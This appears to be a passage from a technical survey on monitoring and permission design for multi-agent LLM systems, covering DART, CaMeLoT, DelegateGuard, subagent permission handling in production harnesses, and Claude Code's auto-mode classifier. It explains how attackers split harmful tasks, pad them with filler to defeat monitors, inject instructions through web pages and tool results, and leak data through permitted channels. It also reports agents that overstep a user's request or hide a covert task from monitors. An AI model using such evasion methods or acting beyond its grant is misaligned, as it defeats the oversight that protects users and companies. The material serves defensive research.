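The 78 per cent in the first row is surprisingly high for a monitor with no memory. It suggests that many of these split tasks still include a step that looks harmful in the agent's own words, even though no single request does. DecompBench's guard models read only the requests, so checking what the agent is about to do may catch some of the harm they miss. However, the two benchmarks use different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

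These conditions also favour a monitor, because one Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated every tool, and no attacker adapted to the monitors.

A monitor can also take its evidence from inside the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, describe a system called DART that uses the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers in which the model represents the text so far. From examples of harmful and harmless runs, DART learns a direction u in which the hidden state tends to move as a run becomes harmful. After each new message or tool result, it adds up the movement:

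A_t = Σᵢ (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u = (h_{t+1} − h₀) · u

Here h₀ is the hidden state after the standing instructions, and the sum runs over all updates up to t. DART raises an alarm if A_t exceeds a threshold. Several small movements can together exceed the threshold, even if none would alone.

Adding up scores this way also adds up noise. If each ordinary step lowers the total by 1 and an attack raises it by 3, an attack after five ordinary steps moves the total from −5 to −2, still below its starting point of 0. DART corrects for this by choosing a direction along which harmless steps average zero, and by removing the main ways they vary.

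On ASEval, a benchmark in which about two of every seven messages or tool results contain an attack, the correction raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 7–40 per cent, depending on the model, to 60–85 per cent, with no false alarms. On MT-AgentRisk, where every message advances the attack, DART caught all the harmful runs, with an average false-alarm rate of 12 per cent.

DART needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from a provider could not install it without the provider's help. DART would also lose most of its advantage in a setting like DecompBench. The intermediate states in its formula cancel, so the total depends only on the first and current hidden states. If the harness clears the conversation, the hidden state starts again and the evidence from earlier subtasks is lost. A monitor that reads a text log from outside can still use that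 evidence, as long as the log covers all the conversations.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

A provider with millions of users can't easily have a model reread every user's full history at each new request. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, looked for a shorter record to check instead. Their attacker asks a well-guarded model many separate questions about biology or computer security, then uses a weaker model to combine the answers. A standard guard model that judged these questions one at a time had an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

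The simplest record is a window of the user's latest requests. An attacker can defeat it by spacing out the attack with harmless requests. If the window holds 100 requests and one in 50 belongs to the attack, it contains only two relevant requests at a time.

Brown and colleagues instead score every request as it arrives and keep the 30 highest-scoring ones, however old they are. A model then reads those 30 together and classifies the user as a threat or not. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained guard model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general model. Keeping the requests seems to help mainly if the model that reads them is good enough to find the connection between them.

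Filler weakens this method too, because harmless requests sometimes get high scores. Suppose a user sends 1,000 requests and ten of them belong to an attack. If 5 per cent of the harmless requests score higher than the attack's, those requests, about 50 in all, fill all 30 places. Brown and colleagues found that enough filler still raised false alarms considerably for every classifier they tried.

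The method suits a provider looking for suspicious accounts better than an office agent deciding about one email. The office agent's record is also much shorter, so the agent can usually keep everything from the current request.

### Rules with memory

When harm depends on the order of steps, a company can write a rule against the dangerous order and have software enforce it. CaMeL, the system that tags data with its origin and permitted readers, checks each tool call as it happens. Its rules have no natural way to require that one step come before another, or that a step happen at all. Nikolaou and colleagues add such rules in CaMeLoT, which checks the planner's program before any tool runs.

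CaMeLoT writes its rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Suppose the office agent has one tool for reading the customer file and another for emailing people outside the company. A strict rule would be:

AG( read_customer_file → AG ¬email_outside )

A means "on every path", G means "at every point from here on", and ¬ means "not". The rule therefore requires that on every path through the program, if the agent reads the customer file, it never emails an outsider afterwards. Now suppose the planner writes this program, simplified here:

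```
sales = read_sales_totals()
if incomplete(sales):
    sales = read_customer_file()
report = write_report(sales)
email_outside(partner, report)
```

CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of states, with one state for each tool call and arrows to every step that could come next. The condition about incomplete sales totals becomes two arrows, one for each answer, because CaMeLoT doesn't try to determine which answer will occur. An existing tool called a model checker then searches all the paths. The path with complete totals satisfies the rule, but the other path reads the customer file and then emails the partner, so the model checker reports a violation. A test run with complete totals would have missed this problem.

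CaMeLoT describes the faulty path to the planner, which rewrites the program. But the strict rule leaves no way to send the partner a report based on the customer file, even after someone has removed the names. The company would probably prefer a rule that allows the email after a person has approved it:

AG( read_customer_file → A[ ¬email_outside U approval ] )

U means "until". After reading the file, the agent may not email an outsider until it has obtained approval. An approval given before the agent opened the file doesn't count, which avoids the danger of an early "always allow". As written, the rule also requires that approval eventually comes, so it would reject a program that reads the file and emails nobody. A weaker form of "until" removes that requirement.

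CaMeL's tags handle this leak more precisely than the strict order rule. They block an email only if its text depends on the customer file, whereas the order rule also blocks a note that the report will be late. This advantage probably shrinks in an ordinary agent, whose planner reads the file itself. Everything the planner writes afterwards could depend on the file, so careful tagging would block nearly the same emails as the order rule. Temporal rules are also useful for duties that have little to do with data, such as closing every incident ticket the agent opens.

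Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as not cutting a computer off from the network without approval. They wrote one safe program and seven unsafe variants. CaMeLoT rejected all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected only the one that misused untrusted data. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this result shows what temporal logic can describe, not how often agents break such rules.

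Nikolaou and colleagues also compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, using temporal versions of CaMeL's policies. Leaving out the 22 tasks with faulty programs, the systems agreed on 59 of 75. CaMeLoT blocked seven programs that CaMeL allowed. Some of these blocks were likely unnecessary, because CaMeLoT treats data as untrusted unless the program alone establishes that it is trusted. CaMeLoT allowed nine programs that CaMeL blocked, mostly because CaMeL could also use information from the run. The researchers therefore run both checks.

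An agent that chooses its steps as it runs has no complete program to examine, but a call check can enforce the same order during the run. The check records whether the agent has read the customer file since the last approval, and looks at that record before each outside email. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried AgentSpec on MT-AgentRisk, its rules didn't fire because each call was permissible by itself. The rules covered only single calls, although AgentSpec also allows conditions that use the history of a run.

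The stored value has to outlast the subagent. If one subagent opens the file and another sends the email, each with its own memory, neither breaks the rule on its own. A value stored in the harness applies to both. The designer then has to decide when to reset it. If it resets after each request, an employee could open the file in the morning and email the partner in the afternoon without approval. If it never resets, the agent needs approval for every outside email once it has opened the file. A reasonable compromise would be to reset it after each approved email, or when the harness deletes the file's contents from the agent's memory.

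None of this helps in the case of the employee who asks about a colleague's calendar and train, because nobody would write a rule against looking up cafés after checking a timetable.

### Objections to keeping a record

A record of one user's activity misses a harm that an attacker spreads over separate accounts. The attacker can also send different pieces to different companies' models. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts take effort to open, since each may need its own payment method and identity check, and that switching between accounts can look suspicious. They cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which the attackers had divided their work into plausible requests. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved, though its report didn't specify how the attackers had spread the work among them.

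That is a partial answer at best, and agents allow a better one because the pieces often have to come together in someone's systems. If the target is a company's database, the company can log every access, whichever account or model made it. But the attacker in Brown and colleagues' study needs only answers, which they can combine on their own computer. No log covers that step, so account histories may be the best record available.

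Long records are also a privacy risk. A full record of the office agent's work would contain the customer data that the checks are meant to protect, and Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of user surveillance. If a running total or a yes-or-no value is enough to catch the harm, a company can keep it for months because it reveals little. A monitor that judges purpose needs the text, so the company can instead limit who reads the record and how long it is kept. Keeping only 30 requests means storing less text, but those 30 are likely to include the user's most sensitive questions.

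Longer records can also make a monitor worse. Pramod and colleagues cite research by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better with less information. They also cite a study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland of an agent that spread a covert task over several changes to a program. Monitors that just received more history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. In Pramod and colleagues' own test, choosing quotations from the record worked about as well as reading all of it. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) mentions two other ways to shorten the record. The MAGE system keeps a separate memory for safety-relevant facts, and TRACE compresses long runs before judging them. All these methods can discard a detail that becomes important only later.

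A monitor may still recognise the pattern only after the agent has done something irreversible. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful run that starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the final goal. In one run, the window lasts from message 25, when the agent decides to send a fraudulent email, to message 68, when it forwards the stolen data.

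On split tasks, the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in only 50 per cent of harmful runs, and the monitor that judged combined intent in 17 per cent. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparations that had not yet caused harm. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model marked where each window opens. A different model re-marked 40 runs and chose the same message in about two-thirds of them.

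An early alarm prevents irreversible harm, but it can also interrupt an agent that was about to behave well. In another test, the agent refused at the point where the original run had turned harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these runs with most models, far above the intended 10 per cent. Some late alarms would also count as timely because they fall within the window, such as one at message 60 of the fraudulent-email run, when the agent has already collected the stolen passwords.

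Timely alarms don't guarantee that the agent stops. When DART detects an attack, it adds a reminder to the prompt and lets the agent continue. On MT-AgentRisk the monitor caught every attack, but 25 per cent still succeeded, down from 84 per cent without DART. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's final reply didn't refuse, so a refusal that came after the damage would count as a successful defence.

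The monitor therefore needs the power to block irreversible steps. The harness can let the agent read, search and draft while the monitor works in the background, then hold each outside email, payment or permanent deletion until the monitor has judged the record up to that call. An agent can send a quarterly report a minute later, but a robot already carrying something heavy across a room may have no safe way to pause, so its planner has to run the check before the robot picks up the load.

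## How much authority should pass to a subagent?

When the planner gives a subagent a task, the harness also gives it some authority, such as tools, files, accounts and the right to start further subagents. Designers can limit harm by limiting this authority. A subagent without access to email cannot send a harmful email, so it needs no monitor to hold its emails for review. The office agent's research subagent needs only a search tool. If it receives everything the planner has, it can also open the customer spreadsheet and email outsiders, and a malicious web page could lead it to do both.

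A handoff can also lose information. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, and the planner passes it only the text of the task. If the employee asked the office agent to keep the partner's name confidential, the subagent has that instruction only if the planner repeats it.

Tomašev and colleagues expect this to matter more as chains of agents get longer. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research, where it means the range of instructions a worker carries out without question. If every agent in a chain accepts any task that breaks no obvious rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom without anyone comparing it with the original request. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that delegated text can even gain a higher instruction rank than its source, because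 harnesses drop the record of where it came from.

### The confused deputy

Operating systems had a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. One of its compilers kept usage statistics in a file in the compiler's own directory, so staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

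Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

No program had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file grew too, and at Hardy's last count contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

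Hardy preferred to replace file names with keys. A key both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a key to its statistics file, and each user would supply a key to the file for their own output. A user with no key to the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it. (The technical term for such a key is a capability, which is narrower than the usual sense of something an agent is able to do.)

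An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads can misdirect it, as the user's file name misdirected the compiler. The same remedy applies. The planner can pass a subagent permission to write to the one file where its notes belong, instead of giving that file's name to a subagent with general write access.

### Narrowing permissions at each handoff

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply this idea to chains of agents. Their rule is that a handoff may narrow permissions but never widen them. Each agent has a grant:

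G = (h, p, L, O, S, d, r)

Here h is the agent that holds the grant, p is its purpose, L is the set of data types the agent may move, O is the set of operations it may perform, and S is the set of destinations it may send data to. The number d limits how many further handoffs can follow, and r records whether someone has withdrawn the grant. An agent with this grant may create another one for a subagent only if

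p′ ≤ p,  L′ ⊆ L,  O′ ⊆ O,  S′ ⊆ S,  d′ < d

where p′ ≤ p means that the new purpose is the same as the old one or part of it. In the office example, trusted software outside the models would turn the employee's request into a grant for the office agent, which would then create a narrower one for its research subagent:

| | Office agent | Research subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Quarterly report | Quarterly report: market research |
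| Data | Sales totals, customer records, public text | Public text |
| Operations | Read, search, write, email, message agents, delegate | Search, message agents |
| Destinations | Drafts folder, search engine, partner, agents on this task | Search engine, office agent |
| Further handoffs | 1 | 0 |

A monitor outside the models checks every action against the grant of the agent attempting it. If a web page leads the research subagent to try to email a stranger, the monitor blocks the attempt because the grant includes neither email nor the stranger's address. The subagent can't get around this by starting its own subagent, because it has no handoffs left. If the employee cancels the report, the monitor withdraws the office agent's grant and every grant created from it, so a subagent still running in the background can't act on old instructions.

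The grant can also stop a leak when the planner carelessly names the company's largest customers in the research task. That text should carry the label "customer records". The subagent may not send anything with that label anywhere, so the monitor blocks any search query that contains the names. This works only if the label stays attached when the planner rewrites the text, and DelegateGuard assumes that it does.

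The office agent's grant has a gap because it lists data and destinations separately. An agent allowed to move customer records and to email the partner is therefore also allowed to email customer records to the partner. A better adapter would issue two grants, one for customer records and the drafts folder, and another for sales totals and the partner. Every action has to fit within a single grant, so neither grant would let the agent send customer records to the partner. The office agent would hold both grants but would have to specify which one it was using, which Hardy's compiler could not do.

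The rule sets only an upper limit. A planner that passes on all its permissions, minus one handoff, has followed it.

### What production harnesses pass on

The source code that Barbaste and colleagues studied shows how different the practice is from one harness to the next.

| Harness | What a subagent gets | What this protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Only tools the planner also has, minus six that Hermes always withholds | Delegation can't add a tool | A shared tool, such as a shell, may still do far more than the task requires |
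| OpenCode | The planner's prohibitions and its rules on folders outside the project | A ban on the planner also binds its subagents | A requirement to ask the user first doesn't carry over |
| Codex | The planner's sandbox and command policy | The subagent stays inside the same operating-system limits | The limits fit the whole job, not the subtask |
| Claude Code, background subagents | Permission rules, with a refusal wherever the user would have to answer | Silence from the user never counts as consent | Anything the rules or the classifier already allow |
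| Mistral Vibe | A read-only profile | The subagent can't change files | The planner may act on a misleading result |

Hermes comes closest to following the narrowing rule, but it restricts access only by whole tools. If the planner and the subagent both have a file tool, Hermes does not limit which files the subagent can read. Withholding the six tools prevents a subagent from writing to long-term memory, scheduling later tasks, contacting the user or starting more subagents. A subagent that has read a malicious page therefore has fewer ways to affect later runs. Users can allow a subagent to start others by giving it an orchestrator role.

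In OpenCode, the planning mode forbids edits to anything except plan files. Subagents inherit prohibitions, so a planner can't get around this one by asking a subagent to make the edit. But OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default, so a subagent still has a lot of freedom there. If the user wants the planner to ask before running certain commands, a subagent with looser rules could run them without asking.

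Codex passes on the same sandbox to its subagents, though it also has roles that can reduce a subagent's tools. Sharing a sandbox is reasonable when every subagent works on the same program. It would suit the office agent less well, because the research subagent would inherit the planner's access to both the sales folder and the network, which together are enough for a leak. Gemini CLI's general-purpose subagent has every registered tool but must stop after ten minutes or 20 turns.

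Claude Code's refusals are a sensible default when the user is away, though one refused command may make a harmless task fail. Subagents in the foreground can still ask the user. Anthropic states that the built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the planner's conversation, which can include standing approvals the user gave with only the planner's work in mind. When Claude Code runs workers under a coordinator, it limits the workers to 16 tools, but these include two shells and a file editor.

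Mistral Vibe is the strictest of the five, and its planner has to make every change itself. Even so, a subagent can read a file with a hidden instruction and repeat the instruction in the result it returns to the planner, which can make changes.

These rules mostly carry over the planner's settings or apply a fixed profile. This makes permissions easy to inspect but often too broad, and none of the rules sets them according to the files a particular subtask needs.

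### How well do narrow grants work?

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, such as sorting email and summarising a contract. They planted malicious instructions in tool results, shared memory and messages between agents. The attacks were meant to make agents send data to an outsider, create a subagent with wider permissions, or keep acting after the user had cancelled the task.

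One small language model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and another did so in 44, and the monitor blocked them all. Better models would probably propose fewer, but the monitor's decision doesn't depend on the model. Every attack involved a request outside the grant, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the software applies its rule correctly.

A more informative test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agents' permissions. Another test covered ten actions the user had not authorised. Five happened after a cancellation, and five sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

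| Protection | Leaks in 26 attacks | Unauthorised actions carried out, of 10 | Ordinary tasks wrongly blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Filter that blocks any message with the secret | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better against leaks than a simple list of destinations. It did better on the other ten actions, because a list contains no information about cancelled tasks or which data may go where.

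All three leaks went through comments on code reviews, which the agent was allowed to write and outsiders could read. In a longer test with several turns, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and those nine also went through review comments. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. A monitor that ignores the content and length of a message makes the same decision about a harmless comment and one that contains a secret, and because it has to allow the harmless comment, it also allows the other.

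The partner's inbox is such a destination for the office agent. The grant can keep labelled customer records out of the email, but if a record has lost its label, only a check on the email's text can find a customer's name.

The starting grant matters even more. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside destination to the starting grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor was working correctly. The monitor blocked the other 15, which relied on cancelled tasks. Every subagent's grant was narrower than its planner's, but the starting grant already allowed more than the user's request required. A company should therefore require a person to confirm each new outside destination before it is added to a grant.

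### Learning what a subtask needs

A planner that follows the narrowing rule still has to choose the subagent's permissions. Asking the employee to list the right files for each handoff would defeat the purpose of delegating. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a way to train planners to make this choice.

The main difficulty is finding examples of what access a subagent needs. A record of a successful run shows which files the subagent opened, but not which it needed. Skills are a better source, because their instructions often list the tools and files for each step. A language model turned skills into concrete tasks with step-by-step procedures. A teacher model then carried out the tasks through subagents, using the procedures to decide what each subagent could access. Another model rejected runs that failed, exceeded their permissions or didn't really use the skill.

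Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed. The researchers removed the procedures from the passing runs and trained two Qwen3.5 models on what remained, so the models had to infer permissions from the task alone. They then tested the models on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents. Precision here means how much of the access a planner grants is necessary.

| Model | Tool precision | File precision | Tasks completed |
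|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, after training | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after training | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

Training on the same amount of data about collaboration or tool use lowered both precision scores, so the improvement probably comes from the examples of permissions. The planners also completed more tasks, which suggests that they didn't become more precise just by withholding what subagents needed.

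Even so, about 40 per cent of the file access that the larger model granted was unnecessary. The benchmark also measures ordinary management rather than resistance to attack, and a planner that has read a malicious page might grant whatever the page suggests. Learned permissions are therefore best used with a monitor that stops the planner from passing on more than its own grant.

### Credentials that survive a handoff

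If agents run on different machines, a subagent also has to prove who it is and what it may do. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how well existing software supports this. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose. They require an agent to stay within its delegated authority even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

They derive eight requirements from this standard. For example, someone must be able to trace each action back to a person's request, and a handoff may narrow permissions but not widen them. Credentials should expire quickly and be useless to a thief on another machine. Most importantly, software outside the model has to make the decision.

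Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in the LangGraph framework and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. With default settings, none of the three met any of the requirements. The Model Context Protocol did better, with short-lived credentials that work only for a particular server, but it can't narrow permissions as they pass from one agent to the next. This is compatible with what Barbaste and colleagues found, because harnesses such as Codex are finished products with their own checks, while these frameworks leave authorisation to the developer.

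Together, existing security standards cover most of the requirements. Some let the holder narrow a credential without returning to the issuer, and others tie a credential to a particular program. But Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines these properties for handoffs between agents. At each handoff, their own system, which is about 160 lines of code, issues a narrower, short-lived credential that works only for the receiving subagent.

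In 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked subagent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it shared the planner's credential. These figures follow from the simulation's design, because its subtasks needed only one or two actions. A real research subagent needs a search engine, and access to one lets it send out any text it has. The system rejected all 200,000 forged credentials, but a stolen one worked if the attacker could pose as its owner.

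Limits on a subagent's authority are harder to enforce when the subagent belongs to another company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that an organisation can impose controls on all its own agents but not on the other organisations' agents they interact with. The office agent's company can limit what it sends to an outside research service, but it cannot ensure that the service applies the same limits to its own subagents. The company should therefore assume that the service may pass on anything it receives.

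### When is delegation worth the risk?

Every handoff creates another place where permissions can be too broad or instructions can get lost, so it should bring some benefit. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. The tools and prompts stayed the same throughout, and each team had about the same computing budget as a single agent.

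| Structure | Tasks completed | Extra turns | Error factor in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, results simply joined | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Central planner with subagents | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Central planner, with messages between subagents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. They don't measure how often teams failed, so they are weaker evidence for a central planner than they seem. Teams of separate agents failed at 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents at 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Teams with a central planner failed at 53.7 per cent, almost the same as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other properties of the teams, the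 error factor alone had no significant relationship with performance.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. In financial analysis, a central planner raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because subagents could study news, company filings and operations separately. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Adding agents also tended not to help once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

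The strongest models in that study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but newer models show a similar pattern. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a network in which each step is linked to the earlier steps it depends on. A good place for a handoff is a link whose removal would split the network in two, because only one piece of information has to cross it.

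With GPT-5.6 Luna, a single agent scored 77.1 on command-line tasks, while four ways of using subagents scored between 69.1 and 75.1. On everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 62.3, and a method that delegates only at such links scored 74.4. That method also scored higher than the single agent on research reports, 55.7 to 52.8. Allowing more agents or further layers of delegation didn't reliably help.

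These studies measured success, not safety, but they suggest that delegation choices that improve one often improve the other. A subtask that needs little information from the rest of the work is a good candidate for delegation, and it also needs few files and permissions. The office agent's market research is one example. If a subagent would need most of the planner's files and the full conversation, the planner should probably do the work itself.

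### The planner as a checkpoint

A planner that receives every subagent's result can look for mistakes before they spread. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses how much this can help. Suppose each of n subagents makes an error with probability p, the errors are independent, and the planner catches each one with probability d. If a single missed error spoils the result, then

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

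If four subagents each make an error 10 per cent of the time and the planner catches none of the errors, the result is wrong in about 34 per cent of runs. If the planner catches three-quarters of them, this falls to about 10 per cent.

A planner will probably catch fewer safety violations than wrong answers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code returns only a subagent's final message to the planner, much as Hermes does, so if the subagent puts a customer's name in a search query, the result may not show it. The planner or a guard model can keep false information out of the report by checking returned results, but only narrower permissions or a check on the subagent's calls can prevent the leak.

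The planner's own errors are also a problem because every subagent may build on them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked errors in several kinds of team and found that they spread quickly through a central hub and more slowly when agents communicated without one. This is compatible with the low error factor that Kim and colleagues found for central planners, because a planner can filter out one subagent's mistake and still pass its own to all of them.

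Choosing models for performance alone could make this worse. On a web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong subagents did better than teams with a strong planner. A company that used this result to save money would make its weaker model the planner, which does the checking.

The narrowing rule also concentrates authority in the planner. If a subagent can never have a permission that its planner lacks, the planner must hold every permission that any of its subagents will need. An attacker who gains control of the planner therefore gets all of those permissions.

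A designer can avoid this by measuring each grant against the user's authority instead of the planner's. In the office example, the trusted software that interprets the employee's request could give the planner no email permission and create a separate grant for a small email subagent, limited to sales totals and the partner's address. The planner would still judge whether the research made sense and write the report, but it could not change what the email subagent may do. A malicious web page could still mislead the planner into reporting false market figures, but it could not change the recipient or, as long as the labels were correct, add customer records.

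## Fixed rules or model judges: errors and costs

Software can hold the email subagent to one recipient just by comparing two addresses. Deciding whether "tidy up the old sales files" covers a spreadsheet that a colleague still uses requires a guard model or a person, because the answer depends on what the employee meant.

A check's position largely determines whether a fixed rule is enough. Fixed rules suit explicit tool calls and motor commands, while a plan in English or the record of a whole run must be interpreted first. Many calls fall in between. For example, a command to delete a file specifies the file but doesn't show whether the user wanted it deleted.

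### Limits that software can calculate

In *VerAct*, Nguyen studied agents that had to respect medication limits, financial thresholds and prerequisite steps. A language model proposed each action, and a separate program with exact rules checked it. Over 28,080 runs with four language models, the agents succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time and never broke a constraint. With guardrails that relied on generated code, they succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time.

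Having the language models check their own actions made performance 41 per cent worse, mostly because they made mistakes about time or arithmetic. For example, suppose a patient may take at most 4,000 mg of a drug in any 24 hours. At 9 a.m., the record shows doses of 1,000 mg at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. yesterday and at 6 a.m. today. The patient may take another 1,000 mg, because the first dose was more than 24 hours ago. A model that counts the first dose will wrongly refuse, and one that misses a later dose may approve too much. A program avoids both mistakes if the record is correct.

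Fixed rules depend on the people who write them, and people tired of approval requests write bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything.

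### How auto mode judges a call

Claude Code originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could also turn off all checks, which is risky outside an isolated environment. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an option between these two, in which a guard model answers most of the requests for the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan.

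Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Reading and searching files needs no check, and neither do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, because the developer can review and undo them. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent, goes to the guard model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

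The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes all tool results, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier. If such an instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier can still block the call because the user never asked for it.

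Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't always tell whether the agent made something up. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a list or invented it. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

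The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise the second stage receives the same input and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
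|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. Here it cut false alarms to about a twentieth and roughly tripled misses.

The 52 overeager actions came from real sessions in which an agent tried to help but went too far. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's words as giving more permission than they did. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change to a program has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

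### Checks at both ends of a handoff

Auto mode also checks the task that the planner gives to a subagent. Without this check, the subagent's own classifier would receive the planner's instruction in place of the user's message and treat it as the user's request. Suppose the office agent ran under auto mode, and its planner told a subagent to upload the customer spreadsheet to an analysis website. The subagent's classifier would treat the upload as authorised. The classifier that runs at delegation can compare the instruction with the employee's request for a sales report and block the subagent from starting.

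The subagent's calls then go through the same tiers and stages as the planner's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions, because a web page may have misled the subagent during the task. If the classifier finds a problem, it can't reject the result, but it puts a warning in front of it and the planner decides what to do.

A warning preserves useful work when the alarm is false, but the planner may ignore it. Like any check on returned results, a warning also comes too late to stop a leak. Anthropic's published rates do not report the handoff checks separately, so it is unclear how often either handoff check fails.

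### Do people do better?

Unlike the classifier, a person can ask a colleague what a request meant. But people soon stop reading approval requests carefully. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of them, and in August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on programming tasks and approved the agent's commands. In each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

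Auto mode also blocked nearly everything the testers blocked. It stopped 800 commands that they approved, and they stopped only 6 that it allowed. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. A distracted person therefore adds little as a second check after a guard model, at least for commands like these.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed, so they may have been less careful than with their own work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, which helps a classifier that lacks a colleague's background knowledge. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for either side, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

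Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer who leaves auto mode and verifies each call by hand whenever a session touches live infrastructure. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual approval were just as safe as auto mode.

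### Why the miss rates differ so much

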